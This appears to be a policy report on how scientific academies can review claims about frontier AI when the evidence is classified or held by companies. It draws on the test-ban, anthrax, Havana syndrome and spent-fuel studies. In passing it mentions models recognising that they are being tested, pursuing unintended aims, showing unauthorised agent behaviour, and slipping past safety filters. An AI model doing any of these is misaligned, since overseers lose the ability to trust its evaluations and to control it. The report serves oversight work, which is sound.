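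Reviewers who doubt a claim in an ordinary draft can look up the paper behind it. When the evidence is secret, they may have only the draft. They can find a gap in the argument, but cannot tell whether the committee has misread an intelligence report or copied a score wrongly. The access agreement should therefore let at least some reviewers and at least one of the monitors inspect the underlying documents. If the committee answers a criticism by citing a secret test result, a monitor who cannot see the result cannot judge whether the answer is good enough.

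Secrecy also shrinks the pool of possible reviewers. The test-ban committee thanked nine reviewers by name, and five of them were from the three weapons laboratories. At least two of the nine had also briefed the committee. They were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Paul Robinson, a former director of the Sandia weapons laboratory. The committee did not state who held a clearance. When only a few dozen experts hold clearances, a committee may also be able to guess from the comments who its anonymous reviewers are.

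This problem is milder with confidentiality agreements, since anyone willing to sign can take part. But a developer would probably object to reviewers from rival firms, who know the technology best, and some academics would refuse terms that restricted their later research. Academies have also written joint reports through the InterAcademy Council, whose panels need review by anonymous experts too. An international panel ruling on classified evidence would need reviewers acceptable to every government holding that evidence.

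The test-ban study shows that a small pool can still include a severe critic. Robinson opposed the treaty and thought that the membership of the Academy's earlier committee, which reported in 2002, had looked like "a stacked deck". At a public event, he said that his comments on the second study had been "pretty tough" (transcript in Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*). He accepted that the committee did not have to follow them and thought it had considered them honestly. He found the published report "quite a bit different" from the draft, though he still opposed the treaty.

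Robinson's account is valuable because he had no wish to help the treaty's supporters. Readers would not normally learn even this much, because the Academies' current guidelines ask reviewers not to disclose their comments or any changes to the draft, even after publication. For a study based on secret evidence, the Academies could let each reviewer publish a short statement of which evidence they could inspect, without revealing their comments.

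### What outside critics could test

Outside scientists found much to dispute in the public version. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia, 2012), a background report for Congress, describes objections by Jack Murphy, a seismologist at the defence contractor SAIC. Murphy argued that the committee had treated detecting a tremor as equivalent to identifying it as a nuclear explosion, which is generally harder. He asked what the committee meant by a "high likelihood" that inspectors would find evidence of a test. He also questioned its use of the explosion size at which a cheat would have a 10% chance of detection. He wrote that observations establish the size that monitors detect 90% of the time fairly well, but that the 10% figure was extrapolated from an assumed statistical model.

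All three objections were about reasoning that anyone could read, but Robinson's were harder to assess. He said that the weapons laboratories had asked in 1995 for permission to carry out very small tests, and that other countries could now do such tests undetected. He did not give the size of those tests, telling the audience, "I'm not allowed to quote the specific number there either, but trust me". He also claimed that the committee had assumed a cheating country would use its usual test site, and that the intelligence agencies believed the opposite. The committee had read the agencies' estimate, but an outsider could not tell whether the committee had overlooked that judgement or disagreed with it, or whether Robinson had described it accurately.

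A committee can make the first kind of criticism easier by publishing as much of its reasoning as possible. Even if a test score has to stay secret, the committee can usually publish the definition of success, the statistical method and the assumptions about an attacker.

### JASON

The US government can also take secret questions to JASON, a standing panel. According to SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, it has 30 to 40 scientists, mostly university professors, who spend part of each summer working on questions from government agencies. Its steering committee chooses the members. JASON can start on a question with people who already have clearances, and it typically does most of its work in a single summer.

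A standing panel such as JASON can also return to a question, which an academy committee could not do because it disbands when it has reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* lists a 2007 review of how the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons age, followed by a 2019 letter that considered the research since then.

JASON has sometimes told its clients that a threat was imaginary. In 2008 an intelligence office asked it about the security implications of high-frequency gravitational waves. JASON replied that the proposed uses were fundamentally wrong and posed no threat, and recommended that independent scientists generally vet such hypothetical threats. Intelligence claims about a rival country's AI programme would benefit from the same review, but they would be harder to settle because they depend less on known physics.

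But JASON is much less open than the Academies. Section 15 requires the Academies to publish at least an abbreviated report, but it does not apply to JASON. The Federation of American Scientists' list describes about half of JASON's reports as unclassified, while the Federation's *JASON Abides* (2020) describes the majority as classified "or otherwise restricted". Both can be true, because agencies sometimes hold back unclassified reports. The Federation reported that the Department of Agriculture refused a request for a 2016 JASON study of crop production, though the study now appears on the Federation's list.

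Other reports on the list are only partly public. Some are redacted, and for others the Federation has only a summary or, in one case, an abstract. The list also includes a 2018 study of satellite performance that was originally unclassified but restricted. The government classified it when someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

JASON chooses its own members, which protects it from political appointments, but it depends on agencies for money. In 2019 a senior Pentagon official abruptly refused to renew the department's sponsorship. The nuclear weapons agency took over temporarily, and Congress then directed the Pentagon to keep using the group.

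Like JASON, an academy could keep a standing pool of cleared scientists under a continuing government contract and appoint members, reviewers and monitors from it. To avoid JASON's secrecy, it would still have to publish every study under its own rules.

### Re-running a sample

If a committee cannot let outsiders repeat a developer's tests, it can repeat some of them itself. It would ask for a list of every result the developer relies on, pick some at random and rerun the tests behind them on the same version of the model.

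Suppose 5% of the results are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen result is right is 0.95, and the chance that 60 are all right is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%. A random sample of 60 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong result. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 0.05 is 60. The calculation assumes a very long list of results. If the company reported only 400, the probability would be about 96%, because the committee would not draw the same result twice.

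| Share of reported results that are wrong | Chance that 60 include at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |

Sample size matters far more than the length of the list, so re-running 60 results gives nearly as much assurance about 10,000 results as about 1,000. A sample of 60 is likely to expose a careless or dishonest record but will probably miss a rare mistake. If the committee finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the results are wrong. If it finds one, the true share could be nearly 8%, and it should re-run more results.

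The committee also has to decide in advance what counts as wrong. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so even a correct score will rarely repeat exactly. If the committee flags any re-run that falls outside the range where 95% of honest repeats would land, 60 correct results would produce three false alarms on average. That is as many as the truly wrong results it would expect in a sample of 60 if 5% were wrong. The committee should therefore re-run each mismatched test several times before accusing anyone.

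A random sample gives every result an equal chance of being checked, but some results matter more than others. If a committee samples 60 of 400 results, the one test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has only a 15% chance of being included. The committee should re-run the tests behind the few results that its ruling depends on and sample from the rest.

Re-running a test also cannot reveal flaws in the test itself, such as questions that were in the model's training data or a task that the model recognises as a test.

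The most serious omissions are tests that the company never reported. A developer might try 20 ways of drawing out a dangerous ability, succeed with two and report only the 18 that failed. Every reported result would be accurate, so the committee could re-run all 18, not just a sample, without discovering the other two.

The committee would have to start from a record that the company did not compile for it. METR did this at OpenAI when it picked messages from the agents' board and looked for the matching transcripts. For tests, the best such record is probably the log of jobs run on the company's computers, or the bills for computing time. The committee could draw 60 evaluation jobs from the log and ask for each one's report. If 5% of the evaluation jobs in the log had no report, the committee would very probably find at least one of them. The method fails if staff ran tests under misleading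 names or on machines outside the log, so the committee should also interview the people who ran the tests. For future models, it could ask the developer to register each test before running it, as medical researchers do with drug trials.

### Two teams and an appointed critic

Much of the secret evidence, such as transcripts, training records and intelligence reports, has to be interpreted, and re-running a test does not check the interpretation. The committee can instead split into two teams that study the same material separately and write down their conclusions before comparing them. If they agree, the conclusion is less likely to depend on one team's choices.

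The overlap between the teams' findings also gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 signs of unauthorised behaviour in a set of transcripts, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's signs. If it also found about half of all the signs, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 16 different signs between them, so about 4 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

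This estimate is usually too low because some cases are easier to spot than others and both teams find the easy ones. It is lower still if the teams use the same AI tool to read the transcripts, because both will tend to miss the cases the tool misses. The teams can also agree on a wrong conclusion if the evidence itself is faulty, for example if the company gave them both the same incomplete files. The method also requires twice as many cleared specialists.

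If there are too few people for two teams, the committee can appoint one member to argue against whoever holds the evidence. If a developer claimed that its safeguards hold, this critic would look for attacks the developer had not tried. If an agency claimed that a foreign rival was close behind, the critic would ask what else could explain the same reports. The critic should raise questions like Murphy's, about whether detection meant identification, before publication.

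The critic needs the same access as everyone else and the right to request more documents. The peer reviewers should receive the critic's written case and the committee's answer, because otherwise they see only the argument that won. An assigned critic may argue without much conviction, so an academy would do better to appoint someone who really doubts the claim, as Robinson doubted the case for the treaty.

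### Running a test on a sealed model

Secured computing can let an evaluator test a model without seeing it, and can hide the evaluator's questions from the developer. The most practical version uses a processor with a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Some recent AI chips have this feature.

The evaluator and the developer would first agree on a program to run the test, and both would inspect its code. The developer would encrypt the model's weights, and the evaluator would encrypt the questions. The chip would produce a signed statement identifying the program it had loaded. After checking the statement, each side would release its key to the sealed area, where the program would decrypt both secrets, run the test and output only the agreed result, such as a score.

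The government could in principle put classified questions to a company's model in this way without either side handing over its secrets. Security officials would have to approve the equipment first, and they might well refuse, because researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from sealed areas on commercial chips, and the attacker here could be the company that owns the machine.

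Governments have considered similar methods for other confidential data. In 2020 the Census Bureau asked JASON whether secure computation could streamline how it collects and processes business data. One family of these methods computes on data that stays encrypted throughout, so nobody has to trust a chip, but it is still much too slow for a frontier model.

A sealed test also leaves the evaluator with little to examine. A score does not show whether the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the evaluator cannot follow up a strange answer. The program could release some transcripts, but the developer would want to vet them first, and a transcript can reveal the evaluator's questions. Somebody would also have to check that the hash of the sealed model's weights matches that of the model on the company's live servers.

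Sealed testing is therefore best for repeating a fixed test on each new version of a model after the committee has examined one version closely. It would also suit the random sample, since the committee could re-run 60 of the company's tests without asking for a copy of the weights.

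## Ruling without seeing everything

Even a committee that negotiates well will probably end its study with some requests refused or unanswered. It can then state what it did not see and narrow its finding, rule on the evidence it has, rely on an inspector who saw more, or decline to find the system safe until the holder produces the evidence. It can also choose differently for each claim, such as ruling on a model's safeguards but making no finding about its aims.

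### Narrowing the finding: the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI's investigation relied heavily on microbial forensics, then a new field, which uses a microbe's genetics and other properties to work out where it came from. In 2008 the FBI asked for an independent review of that science, and the National Research Council published it in 2011 as *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation*.

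The FBI's suspect, the Army microbiologist Bruce Ivins, had killed himself that July as the bureau prepared to charge him, so no criminal court would test the evidence against him. The committee would judge only whether the FBI's techniques were reliable and whether the bureau had drawn the right scientific conclusions from them. It would not weigh the science against the detective work or give a view on anyone's guilt.

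The FBI began by supplying two boxes holding about 9,000 pages, with no written explanation of why it had run each analysis. The samples were coded, often with different numbers for the same set, and some passages were redacted. The committee spent much of its time working out what it had. According to the National Research Council, the FBI always responded to questions, but some answers were terse, and it deflected other questions as intruding on the criminal investigation even after the committee explained that they were scientific. The FBI also never supplied a definitive written list of its scientific conclusions, and what its officials told the committee differed from what the Justice Department told the public.

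The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, between the committee's fourth meeting and its last, and announced that Ivins had acted alone. That November the FBI offered the committee more material. Another 641 pages arrived in December, and officials gave a final briefing in mid-January 2011, a month before the review came out.

The late material included new evidence from an undisclosed overseas site, where the FBI and the intelligence agencies had taken samples after they had been told that al-Qaeda was running an anthrax programme there. Nothing collected in May 2004 grew in culture, but three swabs tested positive for DNA from the Ames strain, the variety used in the letters. When the laboratory retested those three among 15 blinded samples, two were positive again, though not in every repeat. In November 2004 investigators brought back the entire sink and plumbing that had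 produced some of the positive results, and every test was negative. The National Research Council committee, which had only fragments of the data and did not know how accurate the tests were on samples of this kind, judged the results inconclusive.

The committee saw none of the classified files on the subject because, it said, it had learned of them too late, wanted to publish promptly, and had agreed with the FBI that everything it considered would become public. Law-enforcement rules kept the FBI's papers secret during the study, but under that agreement the Academies put them in a public file when the review appeared, so critics could check the committee's reading of them. The agreement also helped to stop the committee from following the most important late lead.

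The committee's findings were therefore uneven, and some were much weaker than the government's claims.

| Question | What the government concluded | What the committee would support |
|---|---|---|
| Which strain was in the letters? | Ames | The same |
| Had anyone engineered it genetically? | No | The same, with strong support from the later genome sequences |
| Did the spores descend from a flask that Ivins kept? | Yes, "conclusively" | The genetics fitted this but did not prove it or rule out other sources |
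| How skilled was the sender? | Significantly skilled | No conclusion, since the work could have taken a few days or several months |
| Was the Ames strain at the overseas site? | No published conclusion that the committee cited | Inconclusive, and someone should review the classified files |

The finding about the flask came from open review and did not depend on secrets. The letters and the flask shared several mutations, and the committee thought some of them might have arisen separately in two different cultures, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored.

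The best reason to narrow a finding is that it should still hold once the missing evidence is released. The classified files are unlikely to change the finding about which strain was in the letters. A committee ruling on AI could narrow its findings in the same way if a developer gave it a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests but withheld the training records. It could report what the model was able to do in tests and make no finding on whether the model had acquired unintended aims.

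Readers may still stretch a narrow finding. KPBS (2011), a public broadcaster in San Diego, reported that in the committee's view the science alone could not prove Ivins was the attacker. That follows from the committee's findings, but the committee had said it would take no position on his guilt. An AI committee that made no finding about a model's aims could easily see headlines saying it had found nothing wrong with them. It should write the sentence it wants journalists to quote and put it next to the finding they are most likely to misread.

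The committee should also say why it left any question unanswered. The anthrax committee did not address Ivins's guilt because the FBI had excluded the question, but it was uncertain about the overseas site because evidence was missing. A sponsor can avoid an unwelcome finding by excluding a question or by withholding evidence. The remedy for the first is a broader task, and the remedy for the second is more documents.

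Who chose what to leave out matters even more. Suppose a developer holds 1,000 reports on internal tests and shows the committee 900, none of which records a dangerous result. If the committee had picked the missing 100 at random, it could be 99% confident that at most one of them recorded a dangerous result, because two such reports would both have been among the missing ones only about 1% of the time (0.1 × 99/999). If the developer picked them, all 100 could record dangerous results. The published finding should therefore give the size of the gap and say who selected it.

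### Ruling on what is available: the embassy illnesses

In late 2016 staff at the US embassy in Havana began to report sudden loud noises and pain or pressure in the head. Some later had dizziness, vision problems and difficulty thinking. Staff at the consulate in Guangzhou, China, reported similar symptoms the next year. The State Department asked for advice on what had happened and how to care for the patients, and the National Academies responded with *An Assessment of Illness in U.S. Government Employees and Their Families* (2020).

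The statement of task allowed for classified reports, but the committee worked without classified evidence. Its chair, David Relman of Stanford University, explained in the preface that much of the detail and many earlier investigations were unavailable because they were classified or restricted as internal deliberations or private health information. A few patients volunteered to describe their cases, but the committee had no individual records for the rest. According to the National Academies, the committee could not link the anonymised data that different clinics held on the same patient, and it received the final report of an investigation by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) only near the end of its term.

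The committee looked for a cause that would fit the most unusual cases. These patients had heard a sound that seemed to come from a particular direction and to exist only where they were standing. The committee compared four kinds of explanation:

- **Insecticides** were unlikely, because there was no convincing evidence of heavy exposure and the medical histories did not match acute poisoning.
- **Zika**, which was epidemic in Cuba at the time, was highly unlikely.
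- **Psychological and social factors** could not easily explain the sudden onset, although they might have worsened later symptoms.
- **Directed, pulsed radio-frequency energy**, meaning radio waves aimed in short bursts, was consistent with the early symptoms. Western and Soviet studies going back more than half a century gave this circumstantial support.

The committee called pulsed radio-frequency energy the most plausible of the mechanisms it had considered. It added that the patients varied widely, that there might be several causes, and that it could not assess where such energy might have come from. In the preface, Relman urged that experts with clearances and full access, including some from outside the government, take up that question.

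The most plausible explanation on a list can still be unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a committee gave radio waves a 35% chance, the other three explanations 25% between them, and something nobody had thought of 40%. Radio waves would be the most plausible mechanism listed, but would probably still be wrong. The embassy committee published no such numbers, so readers had to guess how confident it was. If an AI committee writes that the most plausible reason for a model's low score on a weapons test was lack of ability, it should also say roughly how likely it thinks that is.

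The case for ruling anyway was that the State Department had sick employees and was sending more staff abroad. Much of the committee's advice, such as early treatment and collecting health data before each posting, was useful whatever had caused the illnesses. Working in the open also let the Academies fill the committee with specialists in neurology, hearing and balance without first checking who could get a security clearance.

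Publication was still slow without secret evidence. The committee held its last listed meeting in mid-May 2020, and the Academies released the report on 5 December, according to Microwave News (2020). Peer review caused part of the delay, but the State Department also had the finished text for some of that time while it went through a security review. Relman had written that the recommendations needed action "now". A committee may therefore give up secret evidence and still wait months for its sponsor, unless its contract sets a deadline for the security review.

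### What people with clearances concluded

Several later inquiries could use classified evidence. Most of what follows comes from Lillis (2026), *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*.

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Expert panel for the intelligence agencies | Pulsed electromagnetic energy from outside could "plausibly" explain some cases |
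| 2023 | Intelligence agencies' assessment | No case linked to a foreign adversary, and a hostile campaign was unlikely |
| January 2025 | Updated assessment | A foreign actor was very unlikely to have caused the symptoms, though an official said a few cases could not be ruled out |
| June 2026 | Director of National Intelligence | Recalled both the 2023 and the 2025 assessments |

The agencies still did not all agree in 2025. NV's *У США знову заговорили про російський слід у справі Гаванського синдрому*, a Ukrainian news report, says two of them thought there was a roughly even chance that an adversary had been developing technology able to cause such symptoms. Lillis reports that, around the same time, the government secretly spent more than $10 million on a device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian parts.

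The office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced the recall in a memo. It alleged that the earlier authors had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis, relied on an ethically flawed medical study, and limited the collection of intelligence to protect a conclusion that rested on an absence of evidence. Outsiders cannot check these charges without the files. Gabbard had made the issue a priority and was about to leave office, and officials from the previous administration had defended the agencies' caution. As NV points out, the recall does not mean that the government has identified a culprit.

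The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement, but the government is still investigating. In July 2026, *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a phone-tracking company had joined a federal task force on the illnesses. The commentary *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026) notes that the Pentagon renamed its own team after "directed energy" the same month. *The mystery of the 'Havana Syndrome'* (2026), a New York Times review of a new book that blames Russia, describes the syndrome as one of the least understood stories in modern espionage.

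The Academies' finding and the agencies' assessments did not strictly contradict each other, because the Academies asked what physical mechanism best fitted the symptoms and the agencies asked whether a foreign power was responsible. But directed radio waves need a source, so most readers took the two conclusions as rival answers. Even people with full access to the classified files disagreed for years, so an academy committee that lacks secret evidence should not assume that the evidence would have given it the answer.

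Ruling on public evidence alone is less risky when a committee finds a system unsafe than when it finds one safe, because a single secret test, once revealed, could overturn a finding of safety.

### Two public reports on AI from 2026

The United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026. The panel's co-chair, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its abilities grow, according to the news agency dpa-AFX. The panel also found that no reliable methods existed for controlling highly autonomous systems, and that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions.

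According to dpa-AFX, the panel's evidence consists of documented incidents and general estimates, such as the American and Chinese shares of the world's computing power. Its account mentions no company files or intelligence. The panel could reach its conclusions without them because those conclusions concern what nobody has yet demonstrated. A company that had privately found a reliable way to control AI could refute the panel by disclosing it. But a government could not use the panel's conclusions to judge whether one developer's plan was better than another's.

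The Academies published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* the same year as a rapid expert consultation, which is quicker and shorter than a consensus study. Its main conclusion, according to the Academies' announcement that Kearney links to, was that AI would raise cybersecurity risks in the near term but could strengthen security in the long run, given investment and coordination. Kearney does not say whether the experts saw private test results. They could have reached a conclusion that general from published research. To estimate how large the near-term risk is, or which models create it, they would have wanted results like those from the classified tests under Executive Order 14409.

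### Relying on someone who has looked

A committee that cannot see the evidence may be able to consult someone who has. In the anthrax investigation, a group of agency directors and leading scientists with top-secret clearances advised the FBI for several years. The National Research Council committee praised their guidance but did not adopt their judgement. In the embassy study, the CDC alone had the authority to link patients' records from different sources. But it started a year after the first cases and read the records without interviewing everyone affected. An academy that relied on such an inspector would be limited by the same gaps in evidence. The Research Council took the same risk when it relied on NASA's work on Toyota.

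The inspector may also change its mind. If an academy had based a finding on the intelligence agencies' January 2025 assessment, the recall in June 2026 would have removed the finding's main support, and the academy could not have judged whether the recall was justified.

Candidate inspectors for frontier AI include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the auditors that companies agreed to hire under the White House Accord. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu for a third kind of inspector. Under it, the Department of Defense would designate federally funded research and development centres to assess frontier models for the classified framework under Executive Order 14409. These centres do long-term research for a government sponsor, usually from outside the civil service. Liu names four, including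 MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

The proposal has practical advantages. The centres already hold defence contracts, have secure facilities and employ people who work on AI and computer security. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when the government authorises commercial cloud services for its own use. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but thinks the existing contracts make this manageable.

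Liu's argument for the centres' independence is strong on independence from developers but weaker on independence from the government. The centres would be checking decisions made by the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense. The department already funds the centres and would be choosing who checks its own agency. Liu counts the centres' working relationships with the agencies as an advantage. They do help with access, but an academy would want to know whether a centre had ever publicly contradicted its sponsor. The centres would also be assessing cyber abilities, so they could contribute little on whether a model pursues unintended aims.

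An academy should ask any inspector about access, payment and freedom to publish.

| Inspector | Who pays | Who controls its access | What to ask about publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Developers, through agreements they can decline to sign | Can a developer or a minister delay or shorten a report? |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | The developer | The developer, under the audit contract | Can the auditor publish an unfavourable opinion, or explain why it resigned? |
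| Federally funded research centre | Mainly its government sponsor | The sponsor, and developers who volunteer their models | Can the sponsor stop the centre from telling the academy what it found? |

The academy needs to know which version of the model the inspector tested, when the inspector tested it, and who selected the documents the inspector saw. METR and Redwood Research's time inside OpenAI showed how much an inspector's conclusions can depend on which evidence the company selects.

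An inspector's right to publish matters as much as its access, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the academy thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and the inspector would find such a flaw 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspector reports no flaw, the chance that one exists falls to about 5% (0.04 ÷ 0.84). If restricted access halves the inspector's chance of finding the flaw, a clean report lowers the figure only to 13% (0.12 ÷ 0.92). The result is the same if the inspector has full access but the developer can secretly block half of its unfavourable findings, because the academy still hears of only 40% of flaws.

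The academy should ask to read the inspector's full report, not just the public version, and to question the people who wrote it. If it still has to take a finding on trust, it should attribute the finding to the inspector. It should also state what it would have concluded without the inspector, so that readers know which conclusions will still hold if the inspector later withdraws.

### Refusing to find a system safe

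If a committee does not see the evidence, it can also decline to find the system safe. It then reports only that the developer has not shown the system to be safe, which is different from finding it unsafe. A medicines regulator can likewise withhold approval from a drug whose maker has not submitted its trials.

This approach fits the ban that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, which would last until scientists and the public were satisfied. Under that ban, a finding of "not shown to be safe" is enough to keep it in place. Where the law allows development by default, a developer could ignore the committee's finding unless a regulator acted on it.

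The main reason to count silence against a developer is the effect on incentives. If a committee always narrows its finding to fit the evidence, a developer with bad results can gain by hiding them. Counting silence against the developer penalizes hiding, and economists call the result unravelling. Suppose five developers hold evidence of safety worth 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 points out of 100, and the committee gives any developer who stays silent the average score of the silent group.

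1. If all five are silent, each scores 50. The developers with 90 and 70 can do better by disclosing.
2. The silent group's average then falls to 30, so the developer with 50 discloses.
3. The average falls to 20, and the developer with 30 discloses.
4. Only the developer with 10 is left, and its silence now gives it away.

The argument depends on developers losing little by disclosing and on the committee being able to verify what it receives. If each developer lost 15 points' worth of trade secrets by disclosing, the one with 30 would stay silent, since disclosing would gain it only 10. Two developers of quite different quality would then look the same. Confidential access reduces that loss, which is a good reason for a committee to offer it before treating silence as a bad sign.

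The serious objection to refusal is that it gives a veto to whoever holds the evidence. A developer that wants permission to build has a strong reason to cooperate, but much of the relevant evidence may belong to someone else. An intelligence agency that wanted the ban to continue could keep its assessment of a foreign programme classified. Under a treaty that required evidence from both the United States and China, either government could block a finding of safety by withholding its own. A company that had fallen behind a rival might refuse to release test results the rival needed for its case. The applicant could do nothing about it in any of these cases.

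A committee can limit the veto by refusing only when the applicant controls the missing evidence. If a third party holds it, the committee can narrow its finding or consult an inspector, and name the party that withheld it. The committee can also accept substitutes: a developer that will not release its training records might let an embedded evaluator read them, or run the committee's tests on a sealed model.

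The committee also has to say in advance what evidence would be enough, because otherwise a refusal could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. For some claims, no existing evidence would be enough. If Bengio is right that science cannot currently guarantee against catastrophic harm, a developer could show the committee every file and still fail. The committee should then say that the science is missing, because asking for more documents would suggest that the developer could pass by supplying them.

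### Signs of which response a report took

Committees rarely say which of these approaches they have taken, and one report may use several. Readers can usually tell from the wording of the findings.

| What the committee wrote | Likely approach | What a reader should check |
|---|---|---|
| "We make no finding on X because we did not see Y" | Narrowed the finding | Who chose what was missing, and whether the excluded question was the main one |
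| "The most plausible explanation" or "on the available evidence" | Ruled on what it had | Whether it gave a probability, and whether secret evidence could reverse the finding |
| "The institute assessed" or "officials informed the committee" | Relied on an inspector | Who paid the inspector, and whether the committee read its full report |
| "Not shown to be safe" | Refused a finding of safety | Whether it listed the evidence that would change its mind, and who holds that evidence |

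Where a committee discloses the gap also matters. The anthrax committee said in its summary that it had not seen the classified files, and formally recommended a review of them. The embassy committee discussed classified evidence in its preface, where Relman also called for cleared experts to follow up. Its summary mentioned only a lack of access to "individual-level health and other information", and none of the recommendations listed there asked for a classified review. An official who read only the summary would have learned that radio-frequency energy was the most plausible mechanism, but not that the committee had been unable to see the classified evidence.

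If a report on a frontier model mentions no gaps in the evidence, the reader should look for a list of what the committee requested and what it received. Without such a list, it is safer to assume that the committee ruled on whatever it was given.

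## Publishing a report built on secrets

After a committee has settled its findings and listed the evidence it did not see, the owner of the secrets still has to clear the text. How much the public can then read, and how soon, depends partly on the kind of report the committee and its sponsor agreed to produce.

### Four forms of report

| Form | Who decides | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
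| Fully public | The academy, subject to any security review in the contract | The review of the FBI's anthrax science | The committee may have to do without secret evidence |
| Public, with a classified annex | The academy plans the split, and the classifying agency decides what must go in the annex | The power-grid report as finally released | Most readers cannot check findings that depend on the annex |
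| Classified, with a separate public version | Congress or the sponsor asks for both, the committee writes both, and the agency clears the public one | The spent-fuel report and the test-ban study | Readers cannot see where the two differ |
| Classified whole | The classifying agency | The power-grid report from 2008 to 2012 | Outsiders can neither use it nor criticise it |

A report with an annex is more informative for a reader without a clearance than a separate public version. The main text can point to the annex wherever it relies on secret evidence, so the reader knows which findings depend on it. A separate public version reads as a complete report, and outsiders can't tell which sentences the committee rewrote unless the committee marks them.

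An agency can also classify an entire report that the committee wrote for the public, even if the academy objects. The abbreviated version that Section 15 requires is hard to write if the agency treats every page as secret. Even officials can lose track of a classified report. In 2012 GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission develop a way to locate all its classified studies.

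Company secrets can lead to the same four forms, but the access agreement determines who decides what is published. A committee that gave up control of its text in that agreement is in much the same position as one facing a classifying agency.

### The spent-fuel report

Reactor operators keep used nuclear fuel in deep pools of water because it continues to produce heat. After about five years it is cool enough to move into dry casks, sealed containers of steel and concrete that need no pumps. According to the National Academies' *Executive Summary*, all 65 American sites with an operating commercial reactor had a pool at the time of the study, and 28 plants had casks.

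Wald (2005) reported in *Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes* that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a group of independent scientists argued that terrorists could drain a spent-fuel pool and start a fire "significantly worse than Chernobyl". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, maintained that pools and casks were equally safe. As in the dispute over superintelligence, much of the evidence was secret and the event in question had never happened.

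In December 2003 Congress directed the regulator to commission a study from the Academies, with a classified report due within six months and an unclassified summary for unlimited public distribution due within 12, according to the National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006). The regulator and the Department of Homeland Security jointly sponsored the study, and a grant from the regulator paid for it. The regulator also supplied much of the evidence, was defending its own policy, and would decide which parts of the report the public could read.

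The committee had 15 members and first met on 12 and 13 February 2004. It held six meetings by June, mostly in closed session, and briefed Congress and the agencies on its classified report on 15 July. That was well within the six months allowed, if they are counted from the first meeting. It then met four more times, in August, October, November and January, to write the public version.

The regulator and the committee had been discussing the security of that version since August. In November the Academies sent the regulator a draft, but the two sides could not agree on what to release. A Commission official told Wald that the problem was "aggregation". The draft contained no secret facts, but a reader who pieced the material together could learn something useful.

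A committee cannot meet this objection by deleting one sentence, because no single sentence is at fault. The objection has some merit, and it would probably come up in a report on AI. Such a report might list the kinds of request that a model's filters check, state how long testers needed to get past the filters, and note that the developer had not yet repaired one known weakness. Each detail might be harmless alone, but an attacker could learn from all three where to start and how much effort to expect.

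While the two sides argued about the public text, the committee was also asking for more evidence. It had told the regulator that it had not received everything it requested about the "design basis threat" (the largest attack that a private nuclear plant must be able to defeat) or about how inspectors measure a plant's security. The commissioners met committee members on 24 January 2005 and accepted that the committee needed the information, and staff supplied it on 18 February, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005).

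By then the classified report was seven months old. The regulator said it had provided the material so that the committee could decide whether to revise or supplement that report. The public version contains all the classified report's findings, so the late evidence does not seem to have overturned any of them. In its recommendations, the committee had acknowledged that it had not specifically investigated whether the plants' security measures were adequate, and had asked for an independent organisation to do so. The regulator replied that its inspector general, its advisory committees and GAO already did this kind of work.

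### Criticism of a report nobody could read

In March 2005 the Academies took the unusual step of sending their own version to members of Congress. They had removed the classified information, but the text still contained what Wald called "safety sensitive information".

On 14 March the regulator sent six committee chairmen a letter and a long response to the study. It had a proper reason to write, because Congress had asked what it was doing about the recommendations. But the response was public, while the letter described the Academies' proposed public reports as "inappropriate for public release". The regulator's chairman, Nils Diaz, wrote that the committee had identified some "unreasonable" scenarios and that some of its recommendations "lacked a sound technical basis". His example was the finding that moving fuel earlier from pools to dry storage "would be prudent".

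The committee had been more cautious. Its finding, quoted in the enclosure to Diaz's own letter, was that the regulator "might determine" that earlier movement would be prudent at some plants, depending on plant-by-plant analysis. The letter itself left out this condition and presented the possibility as advice.

The enclosure discussed 14 findings. It printed 13 of them, one without its details, and left Finding 3B for a secret attachment. By the middle of March, the public could therefore read most of the committee's conclusions, each followed by the regulator's comment, but not the reasoning behind them. The regulator agreed with several of the findings.

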